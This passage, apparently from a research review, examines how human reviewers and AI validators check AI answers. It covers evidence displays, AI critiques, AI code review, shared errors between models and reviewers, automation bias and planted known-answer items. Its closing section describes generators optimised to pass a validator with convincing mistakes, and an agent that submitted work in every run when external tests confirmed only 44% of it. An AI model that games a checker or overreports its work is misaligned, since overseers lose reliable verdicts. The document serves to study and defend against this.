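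Asking for a first judgment makes reviewers do the full work before they see the AI's view, so it suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed. *Is That Clear?* also notes that people tend to dislike methods that make them deliberate, even when those methods reduce over-reliance. But the team gets two verdicts from each reviewer, one before and one after seeing the AI's view, so on cases with known answers it can count how often that view corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

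Hiding the verdict is harder in a screening pipeline, where the reviewer knows that every answer in the queue has passed. Mixing in some rejected answers without marking them would make it less certain that any given answer had passed, but the reviewer would have more to read.

### Linking claims to their sources

A display can also make checking easier by taking the reviewer to the relevant place in a source. SymGen, a system described in MIT's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024), does this for text based on tables. For example, when a model writes about a basketball game, it inserts the name of a table cell in place of a fact from the table. A program then replaces the name with the cell's contents, and a reader can point at the phrase to see which cell it came from. The reader can also see which phrases have no link and therefore need more attention.

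People checked text about 20% faster with SymGen than with standard methods. The copying step guarantees that the figure matches the cell, but the model may have chosen the wrong cell. A reviewer who sees a working link may then overlook the mistake. Similarly, the program in the fact-checking study confirms that a word-for-word quote exists, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the page is reliable and supports the claim.

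*PaperTrail* (2026) applies the idea to questions about research papers. It breaks an answer into claims and sets each one beside matching evidence, whereas an ordinary citation opens a source passage for a highlighted part of the answer. This layout helps a reviewer spot unsupported claims, because the space beside them is empty.

Some answers have no outside source to check against, so the reviewer has to follow the reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students saw plain text, and others used one of three interactive displays, which presented the steps as highlighted text, code or a diagram. All three kept the problem in view and gave each quantity its own colour.

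Students using the interactive displays judged 80.6% to 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for plain text. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment provides little evidence on whether the displays also led students to reject correct solutions.

Finding the faulty step is a better test, since a student can't do it by rejecting every solution. Students found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. They took slightly less time with the interactive displays, about 58 to 60 seconds per solution instead of 65, but the difference was not significant. The solutions had four to seven steps, so the benefit may not carry over to a long research proof.

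### Which display for which reviewer

For a **novice crowd** checking facts, the best-supported choice is to show search results with quoted evidence, but no verdict, reasoning or confidence score. The team should show these when the validator's confidence is low, and allow extra time for each case. If an answer summarises a long document, reviewers should also have the whole document, with links to the relevant passages.

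**Practised raters** should work without help by default, with evidence available on request. They gained nothing significant from evidence in the third wave, and verdicts with confidence scores made them worse. A display that helps new raters can stop helping as they learn, and may even slow them down, so the team should regularly compare assisted and unassisted raters on items with known answers.

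The evidence about experts is weaker, because most of these experiments used crowd workers or students. The pathology results suggest that an AI can influence experts too, especially when they are in a hurry. An expert should therefore read the answer and record a provisional verdict before seeing the validator's view. After that, objections linked to a specific step or source are probably more useful than an overall verdict, because the expert can check each one. If there is no time for two passes, the display can mark the steps that most need checking without stating whether the answer passed.

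## Using AI critiques and having experts audit disputes

A critique points to a specific error, so the reviewer can check that one claim instead of searching the whole answer. Someone checking a 300-line program would normally have to consider every line, but if the critique is that the program crashes on an empty list, they can test that case within a minute. OSVerify divides searching and judging between AI models, whereas here the AI searches and a person judges.

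As with OSVerify, a reviewer who only judges the AI's objections will miss any error the AI did not raise. A critique may also make the reviewer less likely to look for other errors.

### First tests on summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether AI-written critiques help reviewers find flaws, on the premise that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Paid reviewers looked for flaws in summaries of texts several pages long. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The reviewers with critiques reported about 50% more flaws, most of them minor, and took only slightly longer.

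Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. Assisted reviewers made more criticisms overall, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

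Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed but not explain why, in which case a critique can't pass that information on to reviewers.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that they trained mostly on planted bugs:

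1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and describes it as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing AI critic three times, and the critic should miss the bug at least once. This keeps the bugs from being too easy.
3. The contractor rates three AI-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that it rates highly.

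Because the bug was planted, the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

The researchers then compared critiques that contractors wrote with and without CriticGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Those with CriticGPT started from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On ChatGPT code in which someone had already caught bugs, they preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time.

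OpenAI wrote in its announcement *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often other people preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones, not a measure of accuracy. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unassisted ones slightly more often, 62.8% of the time, so adding a person did not make the critiques more popular.

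### Real bugs and invented ones

Contractors working with CriticGPT contributed mainly by removing bad comments. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors working with it found about as many real problems as it found alone and reported fewer invented ones, but they still reported more invented problems than people working without it.

A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. In one example, CriticGPT spotted a genuine security hole in a function that was supposed to open files only from a permitted folder. The function checked only whether the file's path began with that folder's name, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. The same critique overstated the severity of several minor points. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate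 critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest score:

*score of a critique = predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages it comments on*

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real problems but also report more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The critiques may have helped people see errors, but the reviewers who had them saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged,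 so the gap between 24% and 6% does not measure the effect of assistance alone. Some reviewers may also have accepted false objections.

In the clearest test of accuracy, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors choose the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem. One solution passed all its tests, and contractors had 20 minutes to identify it without running the code. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get a correct solution to such hard problems, but they generated only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. Critiques had helped people list problems in code with known bugs, but the researchers had not shown that critiques helped people decide whether difficult code worked.

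### AI code review with human approval

CriticGPT judged short, self-contained pieces of code, whereas current tools review **pull requests**, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The tool reads the change and the surrounding code, sometimes runs the code, and comments on specific lines. The author of the change fixes or dismisses each reported problem, and a human reviewer typically decides whether to accept the change.

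*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the tool that OpenAI uses to review all its own pull requests. By October 2025, the tool was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run code than when it was given only the change.

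OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It aims for comments that maximise:

*value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching the bug saves an hour, the comment is worthwhile when it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If catching it saves only ten minutes, that chance must be at least 75%. A tool should therefore report a possible security hole even at low confidence, but omit most doubtful points of style. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses to train code-writing models, preferring too many objections to too few.

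Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the tool works about equally well on both. But in a test on known bugs, the tool found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster when the tool had less computing power.

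A code change made after a review comment does not prove that the comment was right or that the change solved the problem. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less. The programmer might reformat the line without fixing it, or block negative numbers but still let zero through. Alenezi tested a rule that marks a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. When the problem remained, the rule wrongly marked the comment as resolved 72.9% of the time. The test used small programs with artificial histories, so the error rate in real projects could be very different.

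Results from outside OpenAI are less favourable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects accepted 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The second comparison is weak evidence about the quality of AI review, because people may choose to review the more promising changes themselves.

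AI and human reviewers also notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested for the same code. About 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. AI review is therefore more useful as a supplement to human review than as a replacement for it.

### Does AI code review save human work?

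An AI review can narrow a person's attention without saving them time. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted flaws. Some started without a review, some with a GPT-4 review, and some with a review that listed every planted flaw and that the researchers presented as AI-written.

GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. They kept 89% of the AI's points and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged, so they found few of the flaws it had missed. In one program, GPT-4 missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Developers with the complete review usually reported every planted flaw, but even they saved no time, because they still had to check each comment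 against the code.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first rather than ask for help when they wanted it, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code.

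Newer tools are much better than GPT-4, but they don't seem to have solved the shortage of reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as the design of a change and whether it solves the right problem. But developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The survey can't show whether AI review helps, since the busiest teams may use it most. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers get an AI review of their code and fix the problems before they ask a person to look.

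People may also be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human review in open-source AI projects from early 2024 to June 2026. Throughout that period, a second person reviewed around 80% of changes made without AI, but human comments per 1,000 lines on these changes fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For changes made with AI, they fell to 36% of that level. Reduced attention is one explanation, but tools may also have removed many small problems before a person saw the code.

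### How DeepFact had experts audit disputes

A critique can also challenge a reviewer's verdict instead of the original answer. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used such challenges to check long research reports that AI systems had written from web sources. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

The experts were PhD students with at least one first-author paper in the relevant field. They wrote the research questions themselves and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers call their procedure **audit-then-score**:

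1. An expert labels each selected claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, without AI help.
2. A validator checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. The expert compares the two cases and changes the label if the validator's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the validator against the revised labels, which become the starting point for the next validator.

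The researchers ran one unaided round and three audit rounds, each with a stronger validator than the last. The experts did not know how good the validators were. To measure the experts' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 items with known answers among 621 claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Validator | Hidden items correct, of 143 | Accuracy | Share of expert time |
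|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 87 | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 | 85.3% | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first round of labelling because experts rechecked only some of the claims, 361 in the first audit and 182 in the last. The researchers calculated that final accuracy would have been only slightly lower, at 89.5%, if the experts had audited a random three quarters of the disputes in each round.

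### How the hidden items worked

The researchers made 120 of the 143 hidden items by inserting an error into a real sentence from the reports. They based the errors on mistakes that AI research systems make. In one sentence, they swapped two citations, so each finding was credited to the wrong paper. In another, they changed a rate of one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. This method takes little work because the researchers only have to confirm that their edit made the sentence wrong.

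The other 23 items were true. For these, the researchers chose narrow claims with a citation, had a language model check that the source supported them, and then checked them by hand. When they later showed the experts how they had made the items, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts.

The experts scored only 60.8%, even though they knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They made 56 mistakes, and only 23 items were true, so they missed at least 33 planted errors.

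However, this mix of items makes overall accuracy hard to interpret. Someone who called every hidden item unsupported would have scored 84%, better than the experts did after the first audit. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test were unsupported. If the disputes simply made experts more suspicious, the experts would score higher on the hidden items even if they also rejected more true claims. Separate scores for true and false items would show whether this happened.

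### Do experts audit better than they label?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers. Their paper breaks down how experts responded to the validator on the hidden items. The counts are below, and their totals match the first audit round.

| Expert's first verdict | Validator's verdict | Expert's verdict after the audit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
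| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

In the first audit, the experts switched to a correct verdict 32 times and to an incorrect one four times, which raised their number of correct verdicts from 87 unaided to 115. The validator alone was right on 104 items, so adopting all of its verdicts would have produced 17 of the 28 additional correct verdicts, or about 60% of the gain. The other 11, about 40%, depended on the experts choosing between their own verdicts and the validator's.

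Experts accepted the validator's verdict in 32 of the 40 disputes where it was right and in only four of the 23 where it was wrong. They reached the correct verdict in 81% of disputes, compared with 63% if they had always followed the validator. This comparison is better evidence of their auditing skill than the rise from 60.8% to 90.9%.

The experts' judgment may have mattered less in the later rounds, which used better validators. On the full set of 621 claims, DeepFact-Eval alone scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These figures are not directly comparable with the experts' scores on the hidden items, and they may overstate the validators' accuracy, because the validators' proposals helped determine the labels. Still, they suggest that an expert who accepted everything the last validator proposed could have scored fairly close to 90.9%.

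Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the claims again. No group of experts re-examined the disputed claims without AI evidence, so the study cannot separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of a second look. A second look could matter a great deal, because the researchers noticed in a pilot that people's attention faded over long sessions. Unaided raters also improved with practice in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Even without reasons, experts who knew a label was disputed would have known where to look for their own mistakes. A fairer test would tell some experts only that the label was disputed and give others the validator's evidence as well.

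Auditing also helps when AI validators do it instead of people. When Huang and colleagues had the validators audit one another, every pairing was more accurate than the audited validator had been alone. A weaker validator auditing a stronger one did about as well as a stronger one auditing a weaker one. The advantage may therefore come largely from comparing two sets of evidence, regardless of who compares them.

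### When the expert and the AI agree on a wrong verdict

Audit-then-score relies on disagreement to find mistakes, so it overlooks any error that the expert and the validator share. In the first audit, the experts and the validator agreed on 80 hidden items and were both wrong on 16 of them (20%), none of which the experts corrected. Even if the experts had resolved every dispute perfectly, only 127 items (88.8%) would have been correct.

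A different validator can expose some of these errors by disagreeing with the shared verdict. The final score of 130 means the later rounds corrected at least three of the 16. But 13 hidden items were still wrong at the end, and nobody knows how many shared errors remain in the ordinary claims. About a month later, the experts relabelled the ordinary claims and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. They could see all the validators' verdicts and reasoning, so this result shows consistency but not necessarily accuracy.

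To look for errors that the expert and the validator share, a team can also audit a random sample of the claims on which they agree. The person who checks this sample should not see either verdict. In the DeepFact pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first annotator, which increased agreement without making the labels more accurate.

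## Errors that validator and reviewer share, and how to detect them

A validator and a reviewer together usually let through more errors than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose a generator produces 100 invalid answers and the validator passes 30 of them. A reviewer who misses 20% of invalid answers would let six of the 30 through if the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the validator's. But errors the validator misses are often hard for a person to spot too. If the reviewer misses half of the 30, 15 get through. If the reviewer also confirms 20 valid answers, 43% of the confirmed answers would be invalid, compared with 23% if the mistakes were independent.

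A team can easily overlook shared errors if it looks only at the reviewer's overall miss rate. For example, a reviewer might miss 20 of 100 invalid answers, including 15 of the 30 that the validator passed and five of the 70 that it rejected. The overall miss rate is 20%, but a screening pipeline shows the reviewer only the 30 that passed, and the reviewer misses half of those. The team should therefore test reviewers on invalid answers that the validator has passed, not on a random selection of invalid ones.

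Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks fail together:

*share of invalid answers that pass both checks = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of invalid answers that the validator and the reviewer miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example, the first term gives six answers, and a correlation of 0.49 adds the other nine. At the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between models and people, 13 or 14 answers would get through, and at the 0.60 between two models, 17 would. Those correlations come mostly from tasks other than reviewing answers, so they are rough guides. At most, 20 answers would get through, if the validator passed every answer that the reviewer would miss.

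### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model may not catch a validator's mistakes, because models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

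Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between accurate models even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions, so the researchers measured similarity beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Nine models then judged answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the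 Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The self-preference in the UQ test is therefore one case of a wider bias towards similar models.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, but the trend gives little reason to expect current models to make more varied mistakes.

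Voting suffers for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)*

With an average correlation of 0.39, the panel of nine models was equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Many of the items were ambiguous, and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which may have raised the error rate. But on a different task with clear right answers, the panel was also equivalent to about two independent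 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

### What a second model family adds

Choosing validators from different families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models and used simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. In the opening example, lowering the correlation by 0.1 would stop about two of the 15 errors, while halving the reviewer's miss rate at the same correlation would stop about five.

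Model family is also a poor guide to which validators to pair. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. A team would do better to run candidate validators on answers known to be invalid and count how many both models in each pair pass. If one validator passes 30% of these answers, the other passes 20%, and both pass the same 15%, then the second catches only half of the invalid answers that the first misses, even though it catches 80% overall.

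A team without known answers can look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if both models do so, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. The check misses the rest because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. It also requires claims with exact opposites, which are hard to write for a long proof.

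A second model is more useful for finding errors than for voting on them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms. A team that combines objections from several systems will have more of these to check. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper.

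*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges also missed omissions in clinical notes more often than other errors. Five kinds of remedy, including more votes and different prompts, did not fix this. People may not share this weakness. In a study the paper cites, physicians caught similar shares of omissions and factual errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, though only a quarter to a third of each. A reviewer could therefore focus on what an answer leaves out, ideally with a list of what it must contain.

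A person also tends to raise different points from an AI. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that, in reviews of scientific papers, the rate of similar criticisms was about 20% between two AI reviewers, but only 5% to 8% between two people or between a person and an AI. A second model costs much less than a second expert but is more likely to repeat the first model's criticisms.

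### Reviewers who relax after a pass

People may read an answer less carefully when the validator has passed it. This is a form of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or they had a more favourable view of AI. Over-reliance may also reinforce itself. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the people with AI explanations also came to have more trust in the AI that wrote the answers, possibly because they took their own approvals as a sign that it was accurate.

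Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a setup close to a screening pipeline. Thirty-six programmers used an AI agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks, and participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the faulty code at four or five out of five.

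Confidence was therefore almost useless as a warning. Time was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so a quick approval is only a reason to look again. The study had no group that saw the same defects without a pass, so it can't show how many of the missed defects were missed because of the pass.

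Experts working in their own field may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas many of the others used crowd workers with little reason to be careful.

### Blind second reviews and overturn logs

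As with DeepFact's agreed claims, a team can have a second person check a random sample without seeing the validator's verdict or the first reviewer's. This can also show whether the validator's pass verdict affects reviewers. If the first reviewers confirmed 60% of the sample and the blind reviewers confirm only 45%, the first group is probably too lenient. The team can separate the effect of the verdict from differences between people by randomly choosing which reviewers see the validator's verdict.

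The second reviewer must read each sampled answer in full, so checking 10% of answers adds about 10% to the reading. The sample gives an estimate of how common shared errors are, but those in the other 90% of answers remain uncorrected. Blind review also can't catch errors that both reviewers miss. If the second reviewer misses half of the errors that the validator and first reviewer missed, a blind review of all 15 wrong answers in the opening example would still leave seven or eight undetected.

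The validator's verdict still needs to be hidden when the second reviewer is an AI. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about the result of an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) adds evidence for having reviewers judge an answer before they see the validator's result. People searching mammograms for rare cancers missed fewer of them, with no more false alarms, when computer-generated markers appeared after their own search rather than with the image.

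Logging how often reviewers overturn the validator takes much less work, because the pipeline already records both verdicts. To interpret the log, the team needs an estimate of the validator's precision. If precision is 47%, as in the first example of a screening pipeline, then 53 of every 100 passed answers are invalid. A reviewer who overturns only 40 of the 100 must have missed at least 13 invalid answers, and more if some of the 40 were valid.

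Without such an estimate, a low overturn rate could mean that the validator is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of two graders that pass everything, so they agree 100% of the time but detect no errors. The log is most useful for comparing reviewers who receive answers at random from the same queue, or one reviewer's results from month to month.

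### When errors become rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the **prevalence effect**. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that clinicians also missed cancers in mammograms when 1% of cases were positive, although clinicians found the same cancers when half of the cases were positive.

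A good validator could create this problem in quality control. In the earlier example with 960 valid answers out of 1,000, screening lowered the share of errors in what the reviewer reads from 4% to about 1.1%. In a search for discoveries, valid answers are rare even after screening, so a reviewer who has rejected dozens of proofs in a row may be too quick to reject a correct one.

Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Voting increases the error rate when most individuals are wrong. For example, if each person independently misses 60% of errors, a majority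 vote of three people misses 65%.

Researchers do not appear to have tested the prevalence effect directly on people who review AI answers. The nearest evidence comes from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which the reviewer was an AI, not a person. It checked more of the figures in AI-written drafts when told that errors were more common.

The effect also might not carry over unchanged to reviewers of AI answers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more proof before reporting one, rather than losing the ability to recognise it. This shift was often weaker or absent when people received no feedback. In some classification tasks it reversed, and people began to count milder cases. Reviewers of AI answers seldom learn whether they were right, so they might also become too strict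 about minor flaws. However, the students in the blood-cell experiment received no feedback during the main task either. They did know how rare the cells were, and a reviewer who knows that the validator is accurate is in a similar position.

### Known-answer items in the reviewer's queue

Teams can measure how often a reviewer misses errors by hiding known invalid answers among the real ones, as DeepFact did. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. These planted errors may also reduce misses by making errors seem more common.

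In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in 10% of them. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays known to contain a T and gave feedback on those, and false alarms stayed rare. But when students had to look for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra displays. If a team plants only arithmetic slips in the answers under review, its reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at noticing missing cases in proofs.

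Epping and colleagues tested the idea on a commercial platform where 290 people classified images of blood cells. About a third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. In a pipeline, a false alarm would be a valid answer that the reviewer rejects.

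The researchers also used the known-answer images to correct the answers of participants who gave a probability instead of a yes or no. They raised probabilities that were consistently too low, first for each person and then for the group. When 20% of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, matching the real share, groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells after this correction, with about 3% false alarms. Groups that answered yes or no had missed 28%.

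Randomly sampled answers from the pipeline make poor test items when errors are rare. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would halve the measured detection rate. The team therefore has to add invalid answers on purpose. If a reviewer catches all 29 of 29 added errors of one kind, the team can say with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 10% of errors of that kind.

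In the queue of 874 passed answers with ten errors, adding 86 known invalid answers would raise the share of errors to 10% and add about 10% to the reading. Experts would have to prepare these answers and replace them once reviewers start to recognise them. The effect on vigilance may fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they give some reason to spread the known invalid answers through the queue.

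Known-answer items do not always work better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not make screening more sensitive than using two readers. Known-answer items also can't represent errors that nobody has discovered yet, including those that validator and reviewer share.

### Answers optimised to satisfy the checker

A validator's error rates can get worse even if the validator doesn't change. If developers train a generator on the validator's verdicts, or let it retry until an answer passes, they select for anything the validator accepts, including convincing mistakes. If a generator cannot solve a problem and the validator passes 30% of its invalid attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts would pass 97% of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same faults, so the figure would usually be lower, but it could still be far above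 30%.

When a model is optimised for the validator's approval, the reviewer may not catch the errors that get through. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people mistake fluent, confident writing for reliable writing. If the validator also favours such writing, this optimisation raises the miss rates of both the validator and the reviewer.

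The warning sign is a pass rate that rises while the results of an independent check stay flat or fall. Jarmak illustrates this with a curve in which the score that developers optimise keeps rising after independently measured quality peaks. The curve is schematic, not a measurement. Jarmak also reports a related gap in 1,750 runs by coding agents, where one model submitted work in every run but an external test confirmed only 44% of it.

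For this reason, a team should test the validator again whenever the generator, the validator or the training method changes. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges. The test needs answers from the new generator, because the old answers don't contain its new mistakes. It also needs new problems, since the generator may have trained on the old ones. Estimating a TNR of about 70% to within ten percentage points takes around 80 invalid answers with expert verdicts, plus valid answers to estimate the FNR.

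A cheaper precaution is to keep one validator out of training and use it only for monitoring. It will detect answers that exploit a quirk of the first validator, but not those that exploit a weakness both models share. Even the expert verdicts become less reliable if developers have trained the generator on human approval, because its answers may have become more convincing to people in general. In that case, the team needs a check that doesn't depend on how an answer reads, such as running the code, repeating the measurement or having a computer verify the proof.

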